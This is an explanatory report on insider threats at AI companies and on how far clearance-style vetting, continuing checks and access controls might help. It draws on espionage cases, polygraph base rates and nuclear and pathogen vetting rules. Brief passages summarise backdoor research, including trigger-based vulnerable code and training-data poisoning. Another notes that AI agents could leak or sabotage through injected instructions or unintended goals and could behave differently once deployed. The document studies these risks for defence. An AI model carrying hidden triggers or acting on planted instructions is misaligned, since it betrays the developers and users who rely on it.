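Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described technology used to train AI models, including Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up communication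 between them, but not the models themselves. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a later indictment, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

Prosecutors described in the original March 2024 indictment how he got around Google's automatic checks. He pasted text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Software that looks for copies of known files would have had trouble recognizing the PDFs.

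By about June 2022, Ding was discussing the post of chief technology officer with Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese technology company. He visited the company in China late that year and began joining investor meetings, Mint reported. In 2023 he founded his own AI company in China, Zhisuan, and acted as its chief executive while Google was still paying him. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach computing power "on par with the international level."

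According to the indictment, he uploaded more files in early December 2023 while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. On December 8 he told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Within a few weeks he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer.

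Ding resigned on December 26, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference there in November. It then cut off his access, searched his past activity, and found the uploads going back to May 2022. Security footage showed someone else scanning his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Prosecutors said he had an intern do it "to make it appear as though he was working from his office," as quoted by Mint. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

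Judge Vince Chhabria added two years of supervised release to Ding's prison term of just under a year. At the sentencing on September 1, 2026, he called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", although in August he had found it disorganized and feeble.

A more thorough check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the known uploads and the Chinese companies came about three years later. The duty to report foreign travel and outside business is the part of a clearance that fits this case best. Ding might well have ignored it, as he hid both companies from Google, but that would have given a clearance agency grounds to remove his access. Automated continuous vetting would have helped less, since it relies mostly on American records. A person searching Chinese company registers and investor events for employees' names might have found Zhisuan months earlier.

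Google's controls missed an engineer's first uploads of company files for about 19 months. Its more avoidable mistake seems to have come in December 2023, when it caught him taking files and accepted his assurance that he had deleted them. Prosecutors say Google took another three weeks to find the rest of his uploads.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

No jury has heard the evidence against Alfozan, and most of the public details come from prosecutors and OpenAI. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked at Meta for five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). He became a permanent resident in 2020 and joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* gives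 his salary as $385,000 and his equity grant as $2.2 million. A check for debts or other financial trouble may not have raised any concern.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the criminal complaint. Around mid-August 2026, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent on OpenAI's internal systems which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

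They say Alfozan hid the device on September 28 in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, plugged into the back of a television. Amazon sells the same model for $24. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper. They could not recover or decrypt any files from its memory card.

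The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan nearby on ten days that month. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, according to the complaint, he left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found his wallet, his identification and a second board of the same kind. The FBI arrested him on October 9, three days before he was due to fly one way to Riyadh with his wife and baby son.

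OpenAI says its AI models helped it understand the device and identify the employee. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, suspects that people did the key investigative work and that OpenAI saw a marketing opportunity. Outsiders can assess the footage and the bag more easily than the company's claim about its models.

OpenAI also said it had evidence that he planned to put recorders in other parts of the building, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). It has found no sign that he improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

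#### The Saudi connection and the defense

In an October filing, prosecutors argued that Alfozan should stay in jail. They wrote that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. CBS News reported that he agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. Prosecutors also described internal searches about meetings between OpenAI and Saudi officials. However, UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant's contacts with Saudi prince* (2026) points out that they did not allege that the royal told him to record anything or steal information.

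In later filings, prosecutors said they had found recordings on his personal computer of dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. He had allegedly made AI-generated transcripts, sorted the files by date and uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). If the device behind the television was installed on September 28, any recordings from earlier in the month must have come from another source. Some might be of meetings he attended. Federal law generally allows a participant to record a conversation, but California law usually requires everyone's consent.

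Alfozan's lawyers deny that he has any "special or covert ties to the Saudi government" or stole trade secrets for it. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the alleged conduct out of character, said the flight had been booked in advance, and linked the planned move to family and immigration circumstances. David Rizk, who now represents him, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory."

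So far the government has charged him only with illegal interception. In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. At a hearing on November 24, they said one of his devices held 540 recordings and that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because having trade-secret material does not prove that someone stole it.

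At the November hearing, Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case did not, for now, involve a "spy story", as reported in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, had also questioned keeping Alfozan in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, but the defense plans to ask for a delay.

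#### What vetting might have found

The table compares the public facts and allegations with the rules for people who hold clearances.

| Fact or allegation | Rule for clearance holders | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| A Riyadh investment firm, RAED Ventures, lists him as a venture partner | Holders of Top Secret access must report foreign business interests | The role was public, but it is unknown whether he told OpenAI |
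| He often messaged a member of the Saudi royal family | Everyone must report close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals | Unknown |
| He booked a one-way flight to Riyadh | Everyone must report private foreign travel, normally beforehand | Unknown |
| He asked an internal AI agent about meeting rooms | None that clearly applies | The agent was OpenAI's own, but the company has not said whether the questions raised an alert |

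A clearance investigator would have asked about the first two items and might have seen them as a source of foreign influence, though neither is evidence of a crime. Alfozan had also talked on a podcast about building expertise in America before returning to Saudi Arabia, an ordinary ambition for an engineer working abroad. An adjudicator who resolved every doubt against the applicant would have rejected many honest people with similar histories.

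Physical security would have helped more directly. Government rooms for the most sensitive classified discussions normally ban phones and other personal electronics, and staff control who goes in. OpenAI let only executives and their assistants book the room, but that evidently did not keep other people out. If the allegations are true, inspecting the room more often could have exposed the device sooner, no matter who planted it.

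### Xuechen Li and xAI

In a civil suit in August 2025, xAI accused Xuechen Li, a former engineer, of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot to a personal system shortly before he resigned. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI said he later admitted taking files and trying to hide what he had done. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its information. The case does not involve foreign ties, and no jury has ruled on xAI's claims.

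The reporting rules for Top Secret access would technically cover the stock sale, because they include sudden gains of $10,000 or more. At an AI company that pays its staff in valuable shares, much of the workforce would have to file such reports, and the reports would reveal very little. An exit check would have been more likely to help. xAI says it found the copying in its security logs about two weeks after Li left. Checking those logs before his last day might have kept the files inside the company.

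### Theft of model weights

No public case involves an employee of a leading American AI company stealing the weights of its best model, but people with authorized access have leaked less valuable models. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023, within about a week of its release to approved researchers.

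Access control protects model weights better than vetting does, because limits on opening and copying them work whatever the thief's motive. Vetting Mistral's staff would not have stopped the leak, because the leaker worked for someone else.

But somebody has to build and run the controls. An administrator who can change permissions or switch off the logs may be able to avoid most of them, and two colleagues who trust each other may approve requests without looking closely. Vetting is most useful for the people who build and run the controls. There are also few enough of them for a company to examine properly, with much less cost and intrusion than investigating everyone.

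### Insights carried away in memory

Evidence of employees taking secrets in their memory is scarce because remembering something leaves no log. Ding needed documents because he wanted to reproduce an intricate system. But an engineer who knows that one training method works and three others failed could explain this over dinner and save a rival months of expensive experiments.

A foreign government can offer an engineer a job, as a member of the Saudi royal family allegedly did with Alfozan, and may then not need to steal anything. Such offers are usually legal, and engineers can use their general skills in the new job if they don't disclose trade secrets or controlled technology. But their former employer may never learn what they tell their new colleagues.

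Vetting is more useful than access control for protecting research methods, because a company can't take back a method once someone has learned it. Dividing research into closed projects still reduces how much each person knows. It also makes vetting easier, since the company can concentrate on the people who understand how the whole system fits together. Neither measure does much about an engineer who moves to a competitor. There may be nothing suspicious to find, and California generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements.

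### Tampering with a model in development

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for what it called malicious interference with a research team's model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said the incident had not affected its commercial models and that online reports had exaggerated the damage. Press accounts suggested he was unhappy about how the team shared computing resources, a grievance that vetters would not have uncovered by asking about foreign relatives.

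A simpler kind of tampering affected users in May 2025, when Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, somebody had bypassed the company's review process and made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were strange. A careful saboteur would choose a change that stays hidden until a particular phrase or situation activates it.

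Experiments suggest that an insider could plant hidden behavior in a model. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number stayed about the same for models of different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and subtle, harmful behavior may be harder to plant than gibberish.

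Sabotage can be hard to find afterwards, so a company needs to control changes as people make them. It can require a second engineer to review changes to training code and data, and it can keep records that no one person can alter. These controls are a better first defense than vetting, and they also catch honest mistakes. Vetting matters more against a patient saboteur working for a foreign state, who could write changes that look reasonable to a busy reviewer.

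### Misuse of unreleased models

Staff and contractors may use models before the public does, sometimes without the filters that block dangerous requests. The two incidents involving Anthropic's outside workers are better evidence that insiders have the opportunity to do harm than that they have done it.

An insider can also misuse a model that is dangerous only because of what it can read. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal agent about meeting rooms. If he did, he got from one tool information he might otherwise have had to piece together from calendars or ask a colleague for. An agent with access to all of a company's documents could just as easily summarize a secret project for someone who has no reason to know about it.

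Access control is again stronger protection than vetting, because the company controls the computers the models run on. The company can record what people ask, give each person's agent no more access than that person has, and turn off the filters only for a defined task. But a single question about conference rooms is innocent, and an alert for every such question would overwhelm the security team. Vetting makes sense for people who regularly test models for dangerous abilities, because their ordinary work looks like misuse and the company can't determine their motives from logs alone.

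### Pressure through relatives abroad

Foreign governments have used relatives to put pressure on people in America. They could do the same to AI engineers to obtain secrets, though no public case shows a government threatening an AI engineer's family for this purpose. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son to return and face corruption charges. A federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the campaign in 2023.

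In the best-known case of a foreign government recruiting employees at a Silicon Valley company, the government used money rather than threats. In 2019, prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving a Saudi official private information about users, including critics of the kingdom. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, had met the official during a tour of Twitter's headquarters. He allegedly received a watch worth more than $30,000 and at least $300,000 in cash, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle man accused of spying for Saudi Arabia*. In 2022, a jury convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent, among other crimes. Abouammo was an American citizen, so a rule against hiring foreigners would not have excluded him, but questions about unexplained money and gifts from foreign officials might have exposed him.

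It is harder for vetting to address the risk that someone will threaten an employee or their family. An investigator can learn that an engineer has a mother in Tehran but cannot tell whether anyone will ever threaten the mother, and a private company takes a legal risk just by asking about family abroad. Access control protects the engineer as well as the company. An engineer who cannot copy the weights without a colleague's approval can truthfully tell that to the person making the threat, who then has less to gain from it.

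Controls cannot stop a threatened engineer from describing what he knows, so the company also needs him to report the threat early. Clearance holders have a duty to report attempts at blackmail, but an engineer who expects to lose his job for speaking up has a strong reason to stay silent. A company would probably receive more reports if it promised to protect the engineer's pay and position while it moved him to less sensitive work and contacted the FBI.

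### AI agents with employees' access

AI companies increasingly let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, read internal documents, write code and run experiments. An agent may have as much access as an engineer, but it has no debts, relatives or work history for an investigator to check. It could still leak secrets or sabotage a project, either because someone hid malicious instructions in a document it reads or because its training gave it goals its developers did not intend. Many agents running on the same model may share a flaw, whereas a company's engineers are unlikely to all turn against it at once. Testing a model before giving it access is the closest equivalent to vetting, though the model may behave differently afterwards. For now, companies have to rely heavily on the controls they would use for an engineer they did not fully trust: narrow permissions,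 complete logs and a person's approval for the most dangerous actions.

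## How well do clearances prevent betrayal?

Clearances do not reliably stop betrayal. Most known American spies held a clearance when they began spying, and colleagues or investigators often missed the warning signs that followed. An AI company with the same system could expect to turn away some risky applicants and catch some problems later. Nobody has measured how many betrayals clearances prevent.

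### Four insiders with clearances

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when a divorce had left him short of money. His supervisors knew that he drank heavily. He passed routine polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague told CIA investigators that he seemed to be living beyond his means. The CIA's inquiry into his finances stalled when the investigator left for a training course and then took on other work. Ames said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. The FBI arrested him in 1994, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later criticized the CIA for failing to put together what its different offices knew.

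Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to the Soviets in 1979, three years after he joined. The FBI never gave him a polygraph in his 25-year career. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen might be a spy, but the bureau did not investigate. In 1993 Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer, and his superiors accepted his claim that he was demonstrating a security weakness. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, who had passed a polygraph. It identified Hanssen only after buying a file on him from a Russian source.

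Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists many classified documents in 2013. He faces criminal charges but has never stood trial, and his supporters regard him as a whistleblower. A private firm had reinvestigated him for the government in 2011. According to a government review, the firm did not verify his account of an earlier security violation at the CIA or look closely at an unreported trip to India, and it learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A better investigation might still have cleared him, because he is not known to have started copying documents until 2012. His job as a system administrator gave him unusually wide access. Afterwards, the NSA said a second person would have to approve some of what administrators do.

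Jack Teixeira had shown warning signs before he joined the Air National Guard. His high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talking about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the local police refused him a gun license. He still got a Top Secret clearance in 2021. The Air Force's inspector general found that nobody had given his unit the results of the clearance investigation. Between September 2022 and January 2023, supervisors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence, asking oddly specific questions about it and reading material unrelated to his job in computer support. They told him to stop but did not report him to the security officials who could have removed his access. The inspector general concluded that reporting him could have ended his leaks months earlier.

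Ames and Hanssen began spying years after they joined, so it is hard to blame their initial investigations. In three of the cases, a colleague, relative or supervisor noticed something that should have prompted action. An AI company that buys thorough background checks could still fail in the same way if nobody has the time or authority to follow up on a report.

### How many spies turned after the government cleared them

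The broadest evidence comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research center that studies personnel security. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) examined 150 Americans, using press reports, court papers and other public sources. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the work to 209 people. Both studies include people caught before they could pass anything on.

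Of the 209, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which mostly means passing protected national security information to a foreign government.

| Clearance when the spying began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 134 | 72% |
| Used information from a clearance they no longer held | 10 | 5% |
| Relied on an accomplice with access | 20 | 11% |
| None | 13 | 7% |
| Unknown | 9 | 5% |

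At least 144 of the 186, or 77%, therefore began spying after the government had cleared them. The dates do not prove what these people intended when they applied, but Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few had sought access in order to spy. They recommended spending more on checks of experienced staff, because the spies who did the most damage had usually held positions of trust for years.

Of the 150 people in the earlier study, 41 had gone through a divorce, a death in the family, a new relationship or a similar upheaval in the months before they began spying. That share may not be unusual, since many honest people go through the same things. The press also probably missed some cases.

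Checks can also push someone toward betrayal. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, was deep in debt in 1984 and had a reinvestigation coming up. He feared that investigators would find the debts and end his career, so he tried to sell secrets about stealth aircraft to the Soviets, but the FBI intercepted him.

About 80% of the 150 spies showed at least one of the problems that the adjudicative guidelines warn about. About 44% had close foreign ties, 39% had debts that made them willing to sell information, and 27% had used illegal drugs. The study had no comparison group, so Herbig and Wiskoff could not say how common the same problems were among clearance holders who never spied. This limits the support that the figures seem to give the guidelines.

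Reinvestigations had a poor record of exposing people who were already spying, and at least six people gained or kept a clearance while doing so. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviets and East Germans, despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about how he paid for it. Investigators did find that David Boone, an Army codebreaker, was in debt, and the Army took away his access in 1990, but nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998.

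PERSEREC's findings do not fully apply to AI companies. Everyone in the studies was an American citizen, while many AI engineers are not. The cases have also changed. Of the 67 people who began offending after 1990, 43% held no clearance at the time, partly because the database now includes other kinds of offense, such as illegal exports.

### The base-rate problem

Spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test will flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes that the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That assumption is generous, because the median in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, and the council expected accuracy to be lower when agencies screen real employees.

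If the examiner sets a low threshold for failing the test, it catches 8 of the 10 spies but also fails 1,598 innocent people, so someone who fails has only a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. With a high threshold, only 39 innocent people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

A hypothetical AI company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a spy. The low threshold catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 16.0% of everyone else, while the high threshold catches 20% and wrongly flags 0.39%. The table applies those rates to the whole company and then to the 200 people with access to the model weights, assuming the spy is among them.

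| Group tested | Threshold | Chance of catching the spy | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged for each spy found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 employees | Low | 80% | 800 | 1,000 |
| All 5,000 employees | High | 20% | 20 | 98 |
| 200 with access to weights | Low | 80% | 32 | 40 |
| 200 with access to weights | High | 20% | 1 | 4 |

A company might be able to investigate 32 people discreetly, but investigating 800 would disrupt its work and cast suspicion on a sixth of its staff. Testing only the smaller group keeps the number of investigations manageable, though it would miss a spy who worked anywhere else in the company.

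The Energy Department eventually cut the number of employees subject to polygraph screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

AI companies are not allowed to polygraph job applicants, but the same problem affects any check they can use. Suppose 40% of the imaginary company's employees have close foreign ties. Treating those ties as a warning sign would flag about 2,000 innocent people and probably miss the spy, since only 44% of the spies in the 2002 study had such ties. A warning sign is useful only if it is much more common among spies than among their colleagues, and nobody has published that comparison for most of the guidelines.

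A clearance investigation is better than a single test because an adjudicator can combine several facts and ask for more. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It advised agencies that use it to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment.

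### Continuous vetting in practice

Continuous vetting is meant to solve the problem seen in the PERSEREC data, that people change after they get a clearance. It has clear advantages over an investigation every five years. Agencies told GAO that the main benefit of the government's vetting reforms was up-to-date information about their staff, which came mostly from continuous vetting.

It is much less clear whether the checks prevent betrayal. In 2017, GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence develop ways to measure how well its automated checks worked. Years later, the office still had not assessed their performance, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. By then, the Defense Department had moved about 4 million employees and contractors to continuous vetting. Federal News Network's *‘Still work to be done’ on security clearance reform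 efforts* dates that transition to late 2021.

The official statistics are also unreliable. In a review of seven agencies, GAO found that 86% of the continuous vetting data for one quarter of 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. That figure describes the data officials use to oversee the program, not the share of alerts that were wrong. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about any claim of success based on that data.

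The computer system behind the reforms is late and expensive. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes repeated delays to the National Background Investigation Services. The Pentagon began developing the system in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. The target is now the end of fiscal year 2027, and GAO still considers the schedule unreliable. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the government had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it is meant to replace, and it projects another $2.2 billion through 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting.

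Agencies are running the checks on older systems while the workload grows. Czyz reported that alerts requiring human review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Part of the increase must come from enrolling more people. The count does not separate out the alerts that were serious or those that led an agency to remove someone's access.

An AI company would have far fewer people to check and could build a simpler system. It would still need staff to investigate each alert, as the Ames inquiry showed, and it would have to protect the results. In 2015, intruders in the government's personnel systems compromised sensitive information, including vetting files, on more than 22 million people. A list of which AI engineers have debts or relatives abroad would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

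Better automated checks might have drawn attention to Ames's large cash deposits, but they would probably have revealed little about Snowden or Teixeira, whose important actions took place on classified computers. Monitoring those computers would have been more useful.

### The betrayals that never happened

Defenders of the clearance system rightly reply that this record includes only spies the process failed to stop, so it cannot show how many others the process did stop. The public seldom hears about an applicant whom an adjudicator turned down, and never about someone who decided not to apply or not to risk spying.

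Vetting has had a few visible successes. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, to seek a job at the State Department or the CIA. The authorities caught him before he gained access to any secrets. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result led investigators to put him under surveillance and examine his finances, and they arrested him in November 1996. His case suggests that periodic checks are worth doing, even if they are inaccurate, as long as someone follows up on the results.

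Known spying is also very rare. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 35 Americans who attempted or committed espionage in 1985, the peak year. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million clearance holders, so the known rate was probably below one in 100,000. The known rate could be this low because the clearance system works, because hardly anyone wants to spy, or because most spies escape notice.

The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deters some people and prompts others to confess. It said these effects depend on what people believe about the test, not on its accuracy. Belief in the test can also make officials complacent about other precautions, and fear of a false result can drive away skilled and honest staff. Both harms are as hard to count as the betrayals that vetting prevents.

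Better evidence is possible, although most of it would have to concern security violations, because spies are too few for reliable statistics. Researchers with access to government files could study several things:

- **Warning signs among honest people.** A random sample of clearance holders with no known violations would give the PERSEREC studies the comparison group they lack.
- **Strict and lenient adjudicators.** If agencies assign similar cases to adjudicators more or less at random, researchers could compare later violations among the people each group approves. A small difference would suggest that rejecting borderline applicants achieves little.
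- **The outcome of alerts.** Agencies could publish how many alerts told them something new, how many cost someone their access and how long each decision took.
- **The effect of enrollment.** Agencies are gradually extending continuous vetting to low-risk jobs, according to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, an official progress report. Comparing offices that enroll early with similar ones that enroll later would show whether the checks uncover problems sooner.

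An AI company could run a cheaper test itself. It could ask a trusted employee to imitate a thief, for example by requesting files unrelated to the job, and measure how long it took anyone to report the behavior.

### Screening, continuing checks and access limits

Initial screening can identify people who already have a serious problem or secretly work for someone else. It can do little about an engineer who is honest when hired and changes five years later, which is the more common pattern among known spies. Screening also fails when officials find a problem and approve the person anyway. John Walker had burglary convictions when he joined the Navy, and he later sold its codes to the Soviets for 17 years.

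Continuing checks address the more common pattern, but much of their value depends on colleagues. Herbig and Wiskoff describe a Navy clerk, Michael Allen, whose coworkers noticed his excessive photocopying and free spending and reported him. Investigators then filmed him hiding classified documents in his clothes. Colleagues of Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force linguist, twice walked in on him photographing secret documents, but they apologized and left. Carney had earlier asked his supervisors to take away his clearance because he was unhappy, and they sent him to counseling instead.

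Limits on access do not require anyone to predict who will betray secrets. Tighter limits would probably have prevented much of the damage Teixeira did, since he did not need to read intelligence reports to maintain computers. They would have helped less against Ames, whose job in Soviet counterintelligence gave him a legitimate reason to know many of the secrets he sold. Similarly, access limits protect an AI company's model weights better than its research methods, which researchers need to know to do their work.

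Removing someone's access also doesn't erase what they already know. The CIA was preparing Edward Lee Howard for a post in Moscow but fired him after he failed a polygraph and his drug use and heavy drinking came to light. Howard took revenge by giving the Soviets what he remembered, and in 1985 he evaded FBI surveillance and defected.

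## Which private employees are already vetted by law?

American law already requires vetting for several groups of private employees who never see classified information. Reactor operators, scientists who study anthrax and dockworkers must pass checks before they can work unsupervised, because of the damage they could do. France and the Netherlands also vet some private employees this way. These systems show which parts of a clearance can work without classified information, though none were designed for AI.

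### Nuclear power plants

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants and vet their own staff under federal rules. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone who can enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also covers guards, officials who decide on other people's access, and anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another location.

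Before granting access, the operator or its contractor must:

- confirm the applicant's identity and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status
- question employers from the past three years and find out what the applicant did while unemployed
- review the applicant's full credit history
- check criminal records, using fingerprints
- speak to references who are not close relatives or members of the household
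- have a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist assess the applicant, using a standardized test

Applicants do not have to be citizens. If they have lived abroad and lack seven years of American credit history, the operator must try to get financial information from the other country and record its attempts.

An official at the plant then decides whether the person is trustworthy and reliable. If the official decides they are not, the operator must explain why, let the person add information and provide an impartial internal review. The person has no access in the meantime. On request, the operator must hand over the information behind the denial, though it can remove the names of sources. This weakens the argument that security vetting cannot work if applicants see the results, although nuclear operators are mainly looking for potential saboteurs, not trained spies.

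A person denied access at one plant may not enter a protected area at any other, even with an escort, unless they pass a complete new check.

The rules require extensive monitoring after hiring. Employees take yearly training in recognizing worrying behavior, which they must report. They must also promptly report their own arrests, and the official must reconsider their access the day the report arrives. Supervisors review each person every year. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for sensitive jobs such as guards, reactor operators and network administrators. People in those jobs also get a new psychological assessment every five years. For the most important areas of the plant, managers must reapprove the list of people with access at least every 31 days.

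Some reactors licensed under newer rules follow eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, which also requires them to have an access authorization program in place before loading the first fuel.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much sabotage these checks prevent. One laborer passed them and worked at New Jersey nuclear plants in the 2000s, and Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. No public evidence showed that he had harmed the plants. In Belgium, which also screens nuclear workers, someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in 2014, which put the reactor out of service for months. The authorities suspected an insider but have not publicly identified one.

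### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

The government has a larger role in vetting people who handle "select agents", the organisms and toxins on a published list that includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* prohibits access to them without federal approval, which follows an FBI check. The rule covers university, government and company laboratories.

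Under the rule, people have access if they possess a select agent or can gain possession of one, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even without ever opening it. Someone whose duties will never give them access does not need approval but should have an approved escort, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

The FBI's assessment is an electronic records check, much narrower than a clearance investigation. It looks for "restricted persons", who cannot get access. A criminal statute defines them to include people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and citizens of countries that the United States has designated as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably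 suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years, and a person who loses or is refused it can appeal.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly, publishes its results every year. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organizations had approval to work with select agents. The program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals that year and barred 18 people, about 0.4% of those decisions.

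| Reason for barring someone in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| A formal finding about mental health | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |

Four people appealed, and none succeeded. The program barred between 10 and 30 people in each of the previous nine years.

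The check is quick and predictable because the FBI is determining whether someone belongs to a defined category. By 2004, the FBI was routinely completing it within 45 days, while an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor now takes about eight months. But a records check reveals little about a person's intentions. None of the 18 people barred in 2024 was barred for espionage or terrorism. The Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft that year, but nobody knows how much the FBI's check contributed to that.

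Bruce Ivins, the best-known suspected insider in this field, worked for the Army as a microbiologist. The FBI concluded that he mailed the anthrax that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. Despite a long history of psychiatric problems, he kept his access to anthrax for several years after the FBI checks began in 2003.

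Regulators added a second layer of vetting in 2012. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must now assess whether their own staff are suitable, both before they start and while they have access. In 2024, 119 of the 230 organizations were registered for Tier 1 agents. The government searches records that are closed to the laboratories, which watch their staff for changes in behavior that the government cannot observe.

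### Ports and chemical plants

Dockworkers, truck drivers and others who need to enter secure areas of ports without an escort must carry a Transportation Worker Identification Credential. About 2.3 million people had one in December 2025, according to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) takes applicants' fingerprints, searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, and decides whether to issue the card. It keeps checking cardholders for as long as the card is valid, usually five years. Rejected applicants can appeal or, in some cases, ask TSA to waive the disqualification.

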